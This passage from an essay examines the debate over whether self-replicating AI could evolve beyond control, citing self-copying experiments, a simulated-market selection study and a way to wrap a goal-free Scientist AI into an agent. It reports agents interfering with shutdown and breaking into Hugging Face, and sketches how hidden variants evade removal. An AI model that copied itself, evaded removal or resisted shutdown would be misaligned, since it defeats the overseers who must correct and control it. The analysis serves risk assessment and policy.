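Yet he and Friederich had already accepted that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. He now also conceded that it was plausible that self-replicating AI would get loose at some point, either by accident or because malicious people released it, and that it would probably be very hard to stamp out completely.

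The reason, which he takes from Müller and colleagues, is that any imperfect attempt to remove evolving agents leaves behind the ones that are best at avoiding removal. Suppose defenders delete 90% of ordinary copies every day but only 50% of a rare variant that hides better, and the survivors of both kinds reproduce equally fast. The ratio of variant to ordinary copies then grows fivefold a day. If the variant starts at one copy in 10,000, it will outnumber the ordinary kind on the sixth day.

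This can happen only if the copies differ. Exact copies of a file don't, and even a population of 1,000 varied copies would usually contain no such variant at first. An agent that rewrites its own instructions before passing them on would provide the variation. A human attacker could also provide it, without evolution, by altering the next version himself.

For the same reason, Boudry's objection about bats does not cover hostile modification. He assumes that the dangerous design work has to happen through selection over a very long time. An attacker who downloads a model already has a capable system and can add a hostile purpose in an afternoon. A reader of Boudry's essay supported him by observing that feral dogs keep many of the friendly traits people bred into their ancestors, so escaped AI might also stay fairly docile. That is plausible for a model that escapes by accident, but someone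 who releases a model on purpose can remove the friendly traits first.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered the PNAS commentary on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They appealed to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, governments should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They also said that breeders of complex AI can test only how a system behaves, and that such tests may not reveal a rare catastrophic failure.

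They cited the two experiments in which agents copied models to other machines, by Pan and colleagues and by Palisade, as evidence that the threat is near. They accepted that neither result came from evolution, but said that such abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. They also described Palisade's experiment as "unauthorized self-copying". Palisade's researchers had told the agents to do it, on machines set up for the purpose, so the experiment is good evidence that the agents were able to copy models but no evidence that they were inclined to.

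According to the reply, Boudry misread the Wuhan comparison. The comparison was meant to show that all conceivable routes to a new animal-borne disease were known before COVID-19, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them.

Boudry doubted that most virologists would agree that every route had been known, since many had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. Banning wildlife markets would have lowered the risk without removing it. He also objected that the precautionary principle leaves out the harm of going without a technology. His examples were opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots that COVID-19 caused more often. As for testing only behaviour, dog breeders did that for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

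The comparison with dogs is weak here because a breeder who overlooked a bad temper in one litter could put down a few animals, while a developer can't withdraw a published model that has a hidden flaw. The two sides nearly agreed on policy, though. Boudry allowed that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution, and he endorsed the other side's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The Hungarian institute's summary contains a stricter demand, that AI reproduction be under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete". Publishing weights is incompatible with that, because anyone with a copy can make another.

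### Selection without anyone's intention

Boudry's reply depends on tracing a harmful trait to somebody who wanted it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which nobody wanted the trait. The study used populations of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents received the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program replaced it with a new agent that used a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

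In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers were free but each output token cost one unit, so an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The agents did not know the rules, got no feedback and had no memory. A third condition removed agents at random, to show the effect of the rewriting without selection. The figures are averages over ten runs.

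| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Penalizing token use made the agents brief and almost always wrong, because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right. By the last rounds, the surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

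No agent schemed, and nobody selected for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that selecting for one trait can also spread another that nobody accounted for. Boudry could fairly answer that people wrote the payment rule, and that real customers would stop paying for wrong answers once they noticed. The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and it produced nothing like a wish to survive, but it does weaken the idea that breeders get only the traits they select for. If police and security companies, rather than bankruptcy, removed agents, instructions that made an agent hard to find would presumably spread the same way, whatever its maker intended.

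In a third PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest that regulators check for this directly by asking whether a system can "become a lineage". They list five properties to look for. Here is how three cases from this debate compare with their list.

| Property | Altered models on Hugging Face | Palisade's chain of copies | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|---|
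| Makes new copies without help | No, people upload and download them | Yes | No, the experiment's program does it |
| Passes something on | Weights | Weights and the prompt | Instructions |
| Varies between copies | People fine-tune and merge models | Not by design | A model rewrites the instructions |
| Faces selection | Popularity and takedowns | Hardly, since nobody defended the targets | Bankruptcy |
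| Can act on outside systems | Depends on the user | Yes, on test machines | No |

None of the three cases has all five properties, which supports Boudry's view that AI has not gone feral yet. But the cases lack different properties, and a capable attacker could try to combine the ones they have.

Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of every change to prompts, memories and fine-tuned versions, and to release only agents that they can revoke. A company running agents on its own servers could do this. The proposal would not work for an agent that someone builds privately from downloaded weights, because the builder has no reason to keep the records and nobody can revoke the copy.

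### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that tool-like AI has no drives is fairly accurate for models as developers release them. It needs one correction, because some unmodified agents have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had made them hostile. Boudry's point about criminals also holds, since an attacker who writes a purpose into a model had that purpose first.

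The no-drives claim can't guarantee that a release is safe, because anyone who holds the weights can change the model's defaults. This conclusion doesn't depend on the disputed evidence about lasting drives, since running a model in a loop with a standing instruction is enough to produce an agent that nobody around it wants. Publishing a particular model may still be quite safe because the model is weak, hardly anyone wants to misuse it, or defenders are strong, but someone has to check these conditions for each release.

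### Could someone turn Scientist AI into an agent?

Bengio wanted developers to avoid building survival instincts into AI. The safest kind he could imagine had no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world, and he has since developed this idea under the name Scientist AI. Such a system would answer questions about what is true and what is likely to happen. Because it would have no goals, it would be the purest example of tool-like AI.

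If somebody published its weights, an attacker could build an agent around it without changing them. Let $x$ be everything the system has been told about a situation, $a$ a possible action, and $G$ an outcome the attacker wants. A short program asks how likely $G$ is after each action on a list and picks the best:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ P(G\mid a,x)$$

If $G$ is that a stolen server stays online for another week, and the system predicts that $G$ has a 5%, 20% or 40% chance depending on which of three actions is taken, the program takes the action with 40%. It then adds the result to $x$ and queries the system again. The system has only made honest predictions, but together with the program it behaves like an agent trying to keep the server online. More accurate predictions would make the agent more effective.

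This would be harder in practice than the formula suggests, because somebody has to supply the list of actions, and a long plan has too many possible sequences to check one by one. But the attacker can also download an ordinary language model, which could suggest promising sequences. Bengio's point about Auto-GPT applies here too.

His design would still be worth having. A system with no goals should be less likely to develop harmful ones by accident, and a company could use its predictions to block another agent's action whenever the chance of serious harm was too high. The company would have to keep the system on its own machines to watch for long series of questions that suggest someone is steering towards an outcome. Anyone with a private copy could ask as many questions as they liked and use the same predictions of harm to choose the most harmful action.

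In 2023 Bengio also suggested that governments ban AI systems more powerful than about the level of GPT-4 if they have autonomy and agency. A published Scientist AI would comply with that ban until somebody wrote the short program that gave it autonomy and agency, so the ban would have to apply to whoever writes that program as well as to the developer.
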